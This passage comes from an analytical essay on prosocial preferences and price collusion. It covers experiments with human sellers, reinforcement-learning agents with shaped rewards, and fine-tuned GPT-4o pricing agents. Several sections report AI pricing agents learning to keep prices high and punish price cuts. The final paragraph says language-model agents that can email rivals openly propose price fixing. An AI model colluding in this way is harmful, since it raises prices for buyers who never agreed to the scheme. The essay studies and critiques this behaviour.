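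When a robot replaces the buyers, the sellers still have λ = 0.4, but no person benefits from a low price, so θ drops to 0 and the margin rises to 49.4. This increase of 9.4 comes entirely from removing concern for consumers.

Prosocial sellers might even collude more than selfish ones. In the experiments in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, groups made up only of prosocial people sustained high levels of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Sellers who cooperate with each other in this way keep prices high.

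Researchers can also remove the human partner instead of the human consumer. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, Cox, Karam and Murphy had people play one-period games with and without a human partner. Cooperation was slightly lower without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Concern for the partner therefore seems to explain little of the cooperation in those games.

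Some sellers may still show concern for a robot consumer because they wonder who gets its money. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, *Social preferences toward humans and machines* found substantially stronger social preferences toward a machine when participants knew that a person would receive its earnings. If sellers imagined that a person would receive the robot's money, comparing their treatment of robot and human consumers would understate their concern for the humans.

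A human consumer can also change what the sellers expect of each other. A seller with no scruples might expect the other to have some, and so give up on collusion. The comparison measures the total effect of having a human consumer, including both these changes in expectations and any concern for the consumer.

### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

An experiment in Norway suggests that harm to an outsider can eventually make players cooperate more with each other. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) had 120 students at the University of Stavanger play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 40 points per round if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 50 and left the other with 12. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner; otherwise, everyone got a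 new partner.

Half of the students played only this game. For the other half, each decision to defect also sent 25 points to the university's student organization, which looks after student welfare and campus life. When two of these students cooperated, the organization got nothing, much as customers lose when two firms collude.

Concern for the organization should make cooperation harder to sustain. A 75 percent chance of continuing works like a discount factor of 0.75. If players respond to a defection by never cooperating again, selfish players need a discount factor of only (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4. For players who value each point for the organization at *w* points of their own, the critical discount factor is

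δ* = (10 + 25w)/(25 − 25w),

which reaches 0.75 at w = 0.2. Students who cared more than that about the organization could not sustain cooperation with this threat.

| Share of choices to cooperate | No outsider | Organization loses from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first match | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds of the first match | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds of all matches | 49% | 57% |
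| All rounds of all matches | 37% | 48% |

At first the students behaved as this calculation suggests, and cooperated about 20 percentage points less when it cost the organization money. The difference reversed with experience, and in matches 21 to 31 they cooperated 21 points more when it cost the organization money, after adjusting for differences between the students. Pairs also kept cooperating for more of each match.

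Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the reversal with a theory by Malmendier and Schmidt, in which people care more about someone who treats them better than expected. A student who expects her partner to put the organization first may feel closer to him when he cooperates with her instead. Harm to an outsider would then raise the rival weight λ. If w is 0.2, a λ of 1/3 lowers the critical discount factor from 0.75 to 0.36, which more than cancels the effect of caring about the organization.

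Something similar may happen in real cartels. Johnsen and Kvaløy quote a member of the lysine cartel, which doubled the world price of an animal feed additive. Investigators recorded him saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

But the experiment didn't measure what the students expected of their partners or how they felt about them. The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than it looks. Students met only others from their own session of 20, so a habit of cooperating could spread through a whole session. Each version of the game had just three sessions, and the statistical tests allow for correlation among one student's choices but not among the choices of different students in the same session.

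Only the early matches in Norway agree with Cotten and colleagues' result. In Cotten and colleagues' experiment, collusion hurt a participant, who earned nothing if the sellers colluded. In Norway, it hurt an organization that would carry on either way and that served the players too. It isn't clear whether a human consumer would also lose her protection from collusion after 30 matches.

People also differ in how much an outsider affects them. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), two players could harm a passive third person by cooperating. This reduced cooperation particularly among women prone to guilt. Without the third person, men and women did not differ in how often they cooperated. Haucap, Heldman and Rau, in *Gender and Collusion*, cite earlier experiments in which women were more generous and cooperative than men, but it would be wrong to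 infer from these alone that women collude more.

### Firms that can negotiate over social responsibility

The European Commission's guidelines raise the question of whether competitors should be allowed to agree to act more responsibly. Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel tested this in a market where the person at risk was a bystander, neither a seller nor a buyer.

Two sellers each offered a single consumer either a "fair" or an "unfair" good. The consumer valued both at 80 francs, the experiment's currency, and could refuse to buy. The fair good cost 15 francs to make. The unfair good cost nothing to make, but a bystander lost 70 francs if the consumer bought it. The sellers chose which good to offer, saw each other's choice and then set their prices. In one version of the experiment, the sellers could first negotiate over which good each would offer, but they could never discuss prices.

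In theory, such talks change only how selfish sellers behave. A seller who cares enough about the bystander offers the fair good anyway. Without talks, two selfish sellers would both offer the unfair good, and competition would push its price down to cost. If they can talk, they agree that one will switch to the fair good, because sellers of different goods can both charge more than cost. More fair goods are then sold, but the consumer is worse off.

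Before the market opened, each participant made ten choices that measured concern for a stranger. One option was always to take 130 francs and leave the stranger with nothing. The other gave the stranger 80 francs and the participant an amount that fell with each choice, from 125 francs in the first to 80 in the last.

In the first experiment, 136 students at the University of Amsterdam played 24 rounds, with new partners each time. Overall, the talks had no statistically significant effect on how often consumers bought the fair good or on the average price of either good. Consumers bought the fair good in 65 percent of markets without talks and 64 percent with them. The fair good's average price was 25.0 francs without talks and 24.2 with them, and the unfair good's was 18.3 without talks and 16.5 with them.

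Sellers used the talks mostly to offer the same good as each other. The share of markets with two fair goods rose from 43 to 55 percent, which helped the bystander, but the share with two unfair goods also rose, from 13 to 22 percent, which hurt her.

The sellers' own concern had a clearer effect. The odds that a seller offered the fair good were about one and a half times as high for every additional 10 francs she would give up to spare the bystander. Without talks, the fair good sold for about 7 francs more than the unfair one, so buyers paid almost half of the extra production cost and sellers paid the rest. Concern for the bystander therefore raised the price but lowered the sellers' margin.

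Gomez Martinez and colleagues report that the theory held for pairs of completely selfish sellers, who sold the fair good in 20 percent of markets when they couldn't talk and 63 percent when they could. These figures don't fit the rest of their data. Subtracting all other pairs from the totals leaves 43 markets without talks and five with talks. Sellers sold the fair good in 27 of the 43 and one of the five, so its share would have fallen from 63 to 20 percent. Five markets are too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

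The discrepancy matters more for the published version than for the 2022 working paper by Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel, because the published summary gives these pairs more prominence. It also adds an "indication that consumers are harmed on balance", which seems to rest on the same pairs, since consumers in the full sample did equally well with and without talks. Both versions conclude that concern for others matters more than the chance to coordinate, but only the 2022 summary advised against a general exemption from cartel law for such agreements. An earlier version was titled *Can Collusion Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, and the published title replaces "collusion" with "collaboration".

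### From student sellers to real firms

The victims in these experiments are easier to see than those of a real cartel, which usually takes a little from each of many buyers whom its managers never meet. Some of those buyers are themselves companies. In their second experiment, Gomez Martinez and colleagues replaced the bystander with the climate, buying 7 euros' worth of carbon offsets if the consumer bought the fair good or nothing.

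Participants showed less concern in the ten choices, and the fair good's share of markets was about 35 percent, compared with about 65 percent in the first experiment. The students also came from a different group, so the absence of a victim may not explain the whole drop. Talks again had no effect on how often consumers bought the fair good, but this time lowered its price from 34.1 to 27.5 francs.

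Student sellers also know exactly how much harm they do. A real seller would have to estimate it, and could easily persuade herself that her customers can afford the price. The harm was also extreme in Cotten and colleagues' market, where successful collusion left the consumer with nothing. In the linear market, even a monopoly would leave buyers with more than half of the surplus they get from selfish competition. Sellers who refuse to take everything from one consumer may still be willing to collude when the loss is spread over thousands.

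Small stakes are less clearly a problem. Participants in the first Amsterdam experiment earned an average of 7.70 euros, and those in Norway earned about 55. If a seller has a constant θ, multiplying everyone's payoffs by a thousand doesn't change her choice, because the harm to consumers grows by the same factor as her own gain. Small stakes would exaggerate concern only if people became less willing to give up a given share of their gains as the sums grew.

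Student sellers also keep all the profit they make, whereas managers usually receive only part of it. Santore, Li and Cotten (2015), in *Colluding with a conscience*, studied managers who care about their own income and about consumers. Suppose that a manager receives a share *s* of her firm's profit and values each dollar of consumer surplus at 5 cents of her own income. Dividing her objective by *s* gives θ = 0.05/s. If two such managers in the linear market each receive 10 percent of the profit, θ is 0.5, so they have nothing to gain from colluding. At 20 percent, θ falls to 0.25 and their best agreement has a margin of 40. If they kept all the profit, the margin would be 56.8.

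Santore and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Managers collude only if their share of the profit is large enough, and the best collusive price rises with that share. Owners who want a high price can therefore get managers with a conscience to set one by paying them a larger share of the profit. For this reason, Santore and colleagues suggest that limits on performance pay may serve the aims of competition law.

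## Reinforcement learning agents trained to care about other players

A designer can directly change what a reinforcement learning agent cares about by specifying the reward it learns to maximize, whereas an owner can change what a manager cares about only indirectly, for example through pay. In prosocial reward shaping, the agent's reward also depends on what happens to others. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes this reward as the sum of an extrinsic reward from the game and an intrinsic reward that the designer computes from the other agents' rewards.

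Researchers developed these rewards for social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. The main methods date from 2017 to 2022, and newer work such as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* builds on them.

### The test games

Much of this research uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An agent can also spend 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

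In the game Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better if another one cleans.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set the chance of a new apple at 5 percent per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there.

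The Stag Hunt is a simpler game in which two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage. Hunting gives a high payoff only if both players hunt, while foraging gives a modest payoff whatever the other player does. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to forage. Learning agents often settle on foraging because an agent that hunts alone gets less than it would by foraging.

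### Adding up other agents' rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents to maximize

(1 − a) × own reward + a × partner's reward.

Dividing by 1 − a shows that λ = a/(1 − a), so an agent with a = 0.5 has λ = 1.

Suppose that each player gains 2 by hunting together, gains 1 by foraging and loses 2 by hunting alone. A selfish agent does better by hunting only if its partner is at least 75 percent likely to hunt. With *a* = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, because the agent also counts the harm to a partner who hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a higher *a* in either player makes it more likely that both learn to hunt. If one player's *a* is high enough, that player hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do, and the partner learns to hunt too.

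In the two-player experiments with the basic game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. A single prosocial agent had much less influence when five agents all played with each other. In a game where the group's payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar reward with five agents:

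own reward + η × (sum of the others' rewards).

Here η is the same as λ. They tried values from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. The agents' total reward rose but was divided extremely unequally. In Cleanup, whenever the total was above 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing or lost points.

McKee and colleagues found similar inequality in 2020 with their version of social value orientation, which gives each agent

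own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|.

The tangent of the actual angle is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The strength of the penalty is set by *w*. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, with five agents playing at a time. They scored equality from 0, when one agent gets all the reward, to 1, when all agents get the same reward.

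| Target angle | Harvest variant: total reward | Harvest variant: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° for all agents | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all agents | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° for all agents | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the populations with a 90° target, most agents worked for the group while a few collected the apples. The 45° target barely helped in Cleanup, perhaps because equal rewards meet that target even when they are low.

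In 2022, McKee and colleagues replaced the penalty with the weighted sum cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (average of the others' rewards). They tested it in Coins, a two-player game in which each player has their own coin color. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but collecting one of the other player's color also takes 2 points from the other player. Agents with φ = 0° took every coin they could, and their total reward stayed around zero because the losses from wrong-colored coins canceled the gains from the rest. Agents with φ = 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. A perfect learner would do the same at any angle above 26.6°, where λ is more than one half.

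### Guilt and envy over time

Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion to games that last many steps. If there are N agents, agent *i* receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × sum of max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × sum of max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its latest reward from the game and the sums run over all the other agents *j*. The quantity *e* is a running total of each agent's rewards that gradually fades:

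new e = d × old e + latest reward,

with *d* between 0 and 1. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so without this smoothing an agent would incur a guilt penalty for almost every apple it ate.

The guilt penalty worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five agents with the penalty, two consistently cleaned the river. But most of the group needed the penalty, because selfish agents could exploit the others.

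Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest. A single agent with the envy penalty could make the harvest sustainable by fining agents that picked too much, although the fines used up much of the gain. The penalties seem to have worked partly as an early warning, since they no longer helped when Hughes and colleagues delayed them.

Hughes and colleagues also tested the two penalties in simpler games with two agents in separate rooms. Agents with the guilt penalty sent apples to the other room, even when this left them worse off. Agents with the envy penalty removed apples from a richer agent's room, although this gained them no apples.

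### Training with random relationships

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the agents' relationships in every episode of training. Baker divided the agents into random groups, drew random weights for how much each agent shared in the rewards of its group, and scaled each agent's weights to add up to 1. Agent *i*'s reward was then

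sum over all agents *j* of Tᵢⱼ × rⱼ,

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s reward. Agents saw only a noisy version of these weights, and some saw them more clearly than others. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend has to judge from the partner's behavior.

Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 per round if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. During training, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Even selfish players could therefore sustain cooperation, which requires a discount factor of only (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5.

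Agents trained only on their own rewards still learned to defect. The agents trained with random relationships cooperated with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected. In a version with three agents, they also judged partners they had never played against by how those partners had treated others. This reciprocity never emerged when Baker trained agents that shared rewards equally and knew their relationships exactly.

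### When the players are sellers

Du and colleagues define social welfare as the average reward of the agents, which is a reasonable measure in Cleanup and Harvest because everyone affected is a player.

In a market game, the players are usually the sellers, and the buyers appear only as a demand curve. The curve is part of the environment and has no reward, so a team reward for the sellers amounts to their joint profit. In Harvest, an agent that leaves an apple unpicked lets more apples grow for the group, while a seller that holds back a loaf makes bread scarcer. Both choices can raise the players' total reward, but only leaving the apple makes everyone affected better off as a group.

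Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values of *a* above 0.5, so that an agent gives up its own reward only if doing so raises the players' total reward. If the agents are sellers, this limit still allows any sacrifice that raises their joint profit, even if it harms buyers.

The table applies these rewards to the linear market, assuming that the agents learn to maximize them perfectly in a single period.

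| Reward | λ, two sellers | Margin, two sellers | λ, five sellers | Margin, five sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Weighted average, 45° (McKee and colleagues, 2022) | 1 | 60 | 0.25 | 34.3 |
| Weighted sum, η = 0.85 (Jaques and colleagues) | 0.85 | 57.7 | 0.85 | 56.2 |
| Team reward | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Two sellers at 45° charge the monopoly price. With five sellers, the choice between a sum and an average matters a lot. The weight that performed best in Cleanup and Harvest would raise five sellers' margin from 20 to 56.2.

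Rewards can be unequal here, as they are in Cleanup. With a team reward, each seller's reward depends only on total output, so any division of 60 units is an equilibrium, including one in which a single seller produces everything. If one of two sellers has λ = 1 and the other is selfish, the first produces nothing. The selfish seller then produces 60 units and earns the whole monopoly profit of 3,600, so one prosocial agent is enough to cause the monopoly price.

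Guilt and envy have opposite effects on the price. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the one-period model, two sellers with these parameters could settle at any margin from 9.2 to 41.4.

Smoothing makes both penalties stronger. If *d* is 0.9, a one-time lead of a dollar counts as 1 dollar in the first period, 0.90 in the second, 0.81 in the third and so on, for a total of 10 dollars. Ignoring discounting, β = 0.05 then acts like 0.5, which is enough to make the monopoly margin of 60 an equilibrium. Envy also becomes ten times as strong, which makes a margin of about 1 an equilibrium as well. The reward formula alone doesn't determine which of these prices the agents would learn.

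Prosocial rewards can also make it easier for agents to reach a price agreement, because joining one can be a Stag Hunt. Suppose that each seller in the linear market chooses between two strategies. It can produce 40 units in every period, or it can produce 30 until its rival produces more and 40 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.6, the average profits per period, giving later periods less weight, are:

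| Own strategy | Rival starts at 30 | Rival always produces 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 30 | 1,800 | 1,560 |
| Always produce 40 | 1,760 | 1,600 |

These profits meet Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a Stag Hunt, with restraint in place of hunting. A selfish seller does better by starting at 30 if its rival does so with at least 50 percent probability. With a = 0.1, the threshold is 25 percent. Above a = 0.2, or λ = 0.25, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a selfish rival then does best by showing restraint too. Modest concern for the rival could therefore lead both sellers to the monopoly price, although λ = 0.25 would raise the one-period margin only from 40 to 46.2.

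Baker's method could produce high prices in a different way. Its agents are selfish when deployed, but they have learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and to punish defectors. Between sellers, that behavior is tacit collusion. Someone who inspected the deployed agents' rewards would find no concern for rivals (λ = 0).

Tests with people can miss the harm to buyers for the same reason. In 2022, McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins with their agents. The participants rated the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones and were more likely to choose another round with an agent they found warm. But these participants were the agents' co-players. In a market, the co-players would be competing sellers, who have good reason to like an agent that keeps prices high.

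The outcome changes if the designer adds an agent that represents all the buyers and has consumer surplus as its reward. If each of two sellers maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards, then λ = θ = 1 and the price falls to cost. If the sellers use the weighted average at 45°, both weights are 0.5 and the margin is 24. But if 100 agents each represent 1 percent of the buyers, each seller averages over 101 others, so both weights fall to 1/101. The margin is then 39.7, almost the same as for selfish sellers.

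### High prices without concern for rivals

Learning agents can cooperate without any reward for helping others. Jaques and colleagues' main method rewards an agent for influencing what other agents do, whether or not the others benefit. In Cleanup, different versions of this method reached total rewards of up to 392, compared with 275 for inequity aversion and 89 for standard learners. In Harvest, they reached up to 1,073, compared with 750 for inequity aversion and 485 for standard learners. In one case, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements that there was an apple they couldn't see.

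Selfish pricing agents can also learn to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each possible price. Each agent maximized only its own profit and couldn't communicate with the others, but they learned to charge prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish price cuts for a while before gradually raising prices again.

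No published experiment seems to have given pricing agents a weight on rivals' profits or on consumer surplus and then measured the prices they learn to charge. The margins above are therefore predictions, and trained agents might arrive at different ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial rewards can slow learning, because an agent's reward then varies with events it barely affects.

An experiment of this kind would need selfish learning agents as its baseline. If those agents already charge close to the monopoly price, a team reward could raise prices only slightly, while a weight on consumers' welfare could still lower them a great deal.

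The experimenters could also force one seller to expand its output for a period and watch how the other responds. In the linear market, if one of two sellers with a team reward had to produce 45 units instead of 30, the other would do best to cut its output to 15, which would keep the margin at 60. Selfish sellers that sustain a high price by threatening punishment would instead produce more.

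## A language model fine-tuned on selfish and moral preferences

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of how a prosocial pricing agent behaves. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on small sets of examples. One set trained a selfish agent to act out of self-interest, and another trained a moral agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. When pairs of these agents set prices, the moral pair charged less than the selfish pair. A designer might welcome the lower prices, but two agents with the preferences that the moral pair was supposed to learn would be expected to charge more than the selfish pair.

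### The training

The moral agent is based on *homo moralis*, a type of player from economic theory that maximizes

(1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

*Homo moralis* cares about its own payoff in two situations, the real one and an imaginary one in which the other player copies it. It gives no weight to the other player's payoff. The moral weight κ is the weight on the imaginary situation. It is 0 for a selfish player, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

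All the training examples were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The agent had to choose a strategy for both roles, with an equal chance of playing either. In one example, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Lu and colleagues set the agent's beliefs to match the behavior of human players, who answered cooperation with cooperation 28 percent of the time and defection with cooperation 11 percent of the time. Under these beliefs, cooperating first has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, compared with 43.7 for defecting first.

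The selfish agent, which Lu and colleagues call "rational", therefore cooperates as first player but defects as second, since defecting earns it 90 rather than 81. The moral agent cooperates in both roles. Two players who both followed the moral strategy would get 81 each, while two who followed the selfish strategy would average 62.

Each agent learned from 400 such examples, each showing the calculation and the answer. Lu and colleagues chose most of them so that an altruist or a player who dislikes inequality would give a different answer.

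In six games of this kind, the original GPT-4o answered cooperation with cooperation 98 percent of the time, the moral agent did so 89 percent of the time, and the rational agent never did. The results of one game show that the moral training taught more than a habit of cooperating. In that game, mutual cooperation pays each player 45, but if only one player cooperates, that player gets 10 and the other gets 90, an average of 50. The best strategy for everyone to follow is therefore to defect first and to cooperate in response to defection. A version of the moral agent trained without cues about its identity chose this strategy every time, although the main version chose it much less consistently.

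### What universalizing means for a seller

In the linear market, a seller of this type maximizes

(1 − κ)q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂) + κq₁(120 − 2q₁).

The second term is what the seller would earn if its rival produced the same amount. It is highest at 30 units, which is half the monopoly output. "Everyone" here includes both sellers but not buyers.

Suppose both firms produce q. One more unit changes a firm's actual profit by 120 − 3q and its imaginary profit by 120 − 4q. Weighting the two and setting the sum to zero gives 120 = (3 + κ)q, so total output is

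Q = 240/(3 + κ).

This is the formula for two sellers with rival weight λ = κ, so two moral sellers with κ = 0.5 would raise the margin from 40 to 51.4.

If the rival makes 6 more units, a selfish seller cuts its own output by 3 and a seller with λ = 0.5 cuts it by 4.5. A seller with κ = 0.5 cuts it by only 1, because half of its objective does not depend on what the rival actually does.

Repeated play doesn't reverse the prediction. In the linear market, the critical discount factor for moral sellers is again the same as for sellers with λ = κ, so morality makes an agreement slightly easier to keep. But Alger and Weibull (2017) show in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that both altruism and this kind of morality can make cooperation harder to sustain in repeated games.

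### The pricing experiment

Lu and colleagues took their market and most of their instructions from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents sell slightly different products that each cost 1 to make, and set prices for 300 periods. They see past prices and their own sales and profits, and write notes for their next turn, but they can't communicate with each other. The one-period equilibrium price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

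Fish and colleagues ran this market with GPT-4 under two prompts, 21 times each. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second said that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the one-period equilibrium under both prompts, but they were higher under the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues call this "algorithmic collusion", meaning high prices that algorithms reach without anyone designing them to. When they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

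There is also some evidence of why prices stayed high. When runs were reset to an early period and an agent's notes were replaced with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

Lu and colleagues label the two prompts "collusive" and "competitive", although neither mentions collusion. The table gives the average prices under each prompt over the last 20 periods.

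| Agents | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two rational agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Rational agent facing a moral one | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral agent facing a rational one | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The moral pair charged the lowest prices under both prompts. Under the undercutting prompt, it charged less than selfish sellers would in a single period.

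The moral agents also tended to settle on a price and keep it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this rigidity helped keep prices high in the mixed pair, because the rational agent could keep its price high without being undercut, and earn more than the moral agent. This fits the theory fairly well, since a universalizing seller should respond little to its rival. In a single period, a moral seller with κ = 0.5 would charge about 1.69 in this market and its selfish rival about 1.57. The moral agent charged more than its rival under both prompts, but the gap was much smaller than the theory predicts.

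The mixed pair charged higher prices than either matched pair of fine-tuned agents under the undercutting prompt. Under the profit prompt, however, two rational agents charged more than the mixed pair, so rigidity did not make the mixed pair the most expensive in general.

### Lower prices than the preferences predict

The moral pair's low price is inconsistent with the utility function that Lu and colleagues used, though they regard it as consistent with a preference for outcomes "that could be universalized". If both sellers charge 1.436, each earns 20.7 per period, compared with 22.3 at the one-period equilibrium and 33.7 at the monopoly price. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price therefore has a reason to charge more.

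The formula predicts a one-period price of 1.71 in this market for two sellers with κ = 0.5. The moral pair charged less than that, even under the profit prompt.

The agents may not have learned the preferences that Lu and colleagues intended, so a fairer test uses estimates of the preferences the agents did learn. Lu and colleagues estimated these by fitting a utility function to each agent's choices in the prisoner's dilemmas and two other kinds of game. The function includes κ as well as Fehr and Schmidt's parameters for envy (α) and guilt (β).

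In a market, κ and guilt both discourage price cuts. When prices are equal, a seller with all three motives has no reason to change its price if a fixed rival weight between (κ − α)/(1 + α) and (κ + β)/(1 − β) would produce that price. The estimates therefore imply a range of one-period prices for each pair.

| Agent | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Moral weight (κ) | Implied one-period price | Actual prices |
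|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.48 to monopoly or above | 1.838 and 1.528 |
| Rational | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.56 to 1.71 | 1.726 and 1.475 |
| Moral | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.67 to monopoly or above | 1.639 and 1.436 |

Prices fall as κ rises across the three agents, the reverse of the predicted order. Guilt matches the prices a little better, since GPT-4o has the most guilt and charged the most, as the theory allows. But the moral agent has twice as much guilt as the rational agent and charged less.

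Both of GPT-4o's prices fall within its range, but the moral agent's two prices are below its range. Lu and colleagues warn that these estimates summarize behavior and may not describe what happens inside the model. The estimates still predict that the moral agent would be the least likely of the three to charge a low price, but it charged the lowest.

### What could have lowered the price

The price differences could well be due to chance, because Lu and colleagues ran each matched pair only three times under each prompt. (They report three runs for the mixed pair in their text but two in the note to their figure.) Each average combines 60 periods, but periods from the same run are not independent. If moral and rational pairs priced alike, all three moral runs would come out below all three rational runs one time in 20. The three matched pairs ranked in the same order under both prompts,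 but random orders would match one time in six.

The base model also seems to matter at least as much as the moral training. Under the undercutting prompt, Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents charged 1.69 on average, while Lu and colleagues' unmodified GPT-4o agents charged 1.53, a difference of 0.16. The moral and rational pairs differed by only 0.04 under the same prompt.

Chance could easily explain a gap of that size. It is a less convincing explanation for why the moral pair didn't charge far more than the rational pair, since a κ of 0.5 should have raised the one-period price by 0.24.

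Fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's preferences over payoffs. Lu and colleagues report that it raised GPT-4o's score on a test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, from 0.22 to 0.84, even though the prisoner's dilemmas involved no harmful requests. Both fine-tuned agents also charged less than GPT-4o, so part of the drop in prices may come from their shared training, such as practice in calculating payoffs step by step.

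The moral training may also have taught the utility function imperfectly. The published template for the moral agent's reasoning has a mistake in its rule for responding to defection. The rule applies the moral term when the agent's strategy is to cooperate first, but under the formula the term matters only when that strategy is to defect first. An agent can also learn to universalize in a two-player game with four possible outcomes without applying the idea to a market, where it has to work out for itself what would happen if both sellers charged the same price.

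A more hopeful explanation is that the model inferred a concern for buyers. The instructions in the moral training examples referred to "the right thing to do", and GPT-4o had already learned from human writing, which rarely describes charging customers the monopoly price as doing right by them. The fine-tuning might therefore have strengthened a broader idea of morality than the one in the formula.

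This inferred concern would have to be strong if the agent had also learned the formula. Two sellers with κ = 0.5 would need a consumer weight θ of about 0.5 to charge 1.436. If the agent didn't apply the formula to prices at all, a θ of about 0.08 would be enough.

There is no direct evidence of concern for consumers. The pricing prompt mentioned customers only to say that none would pay more than 4.51, and the system message called the agent a "helpful AI pricing assistant" without giving it a moral goal. The agents wrote down their reasoning in every period, but Lu and colleagues don't report whether the moral agents mentioned fairness to buyers. They describe the moral agents under the undercutting prompt as willing to take risks with low prices, which could come from the prompt's advice to explore. An agent that tries a low price early and then rarely changes it would also have a low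 average price.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A follow-up experiment could keep the payoffs but remove the buyers. Researchers would calculate both sellers' profits at a range of prices and present them to the agents as a two-player game, with neutral labels for the actions and no mention of a market. They would then present the same numbers as prices, once with a computer program as the buyer and once with people who would pay more if prices rose. This would extend Cotten and colleagues' comparison of human and robot consumers.

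If the moral agents learned the utility function, they should choose the actions that correspond to higher prices in the neutral game. If they chose those actions but charged less when the buyers were people, the model would have added a concern for buyers that is not in the utility function. If they chose the low-price actions even in the neutral game, concern for buyers could not be the reason, and the training would have taught them something other than the utility function.

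To account for chance, the researchers would need at least as many runs as Fish and colleagues used. They would also need several separately trained copies of each agent, because repeated runs of one copy share its quirks. They could train copies with different values of κ to see whether prices rise with κ. To measure the effect of fine-tuning itself, they would need a control model fine-tuned on calculations of the same length that involve no other player.

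Researchers could then test the moral agent's reasoning directly, using Fish and colleagues' method of replacing an agent's notes. They could insert a sentence about what both sellers would earn at the same price, or one about what customers can afford, and see which changes the agent's price.

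## Language model agents that formed cartels while told to make money

Lu and colleagues' agents could see each other's prices but could not communicate. When language model agents can email their competitors, some openly propose fixing prices, even though their instructions mention only making money for themselves.

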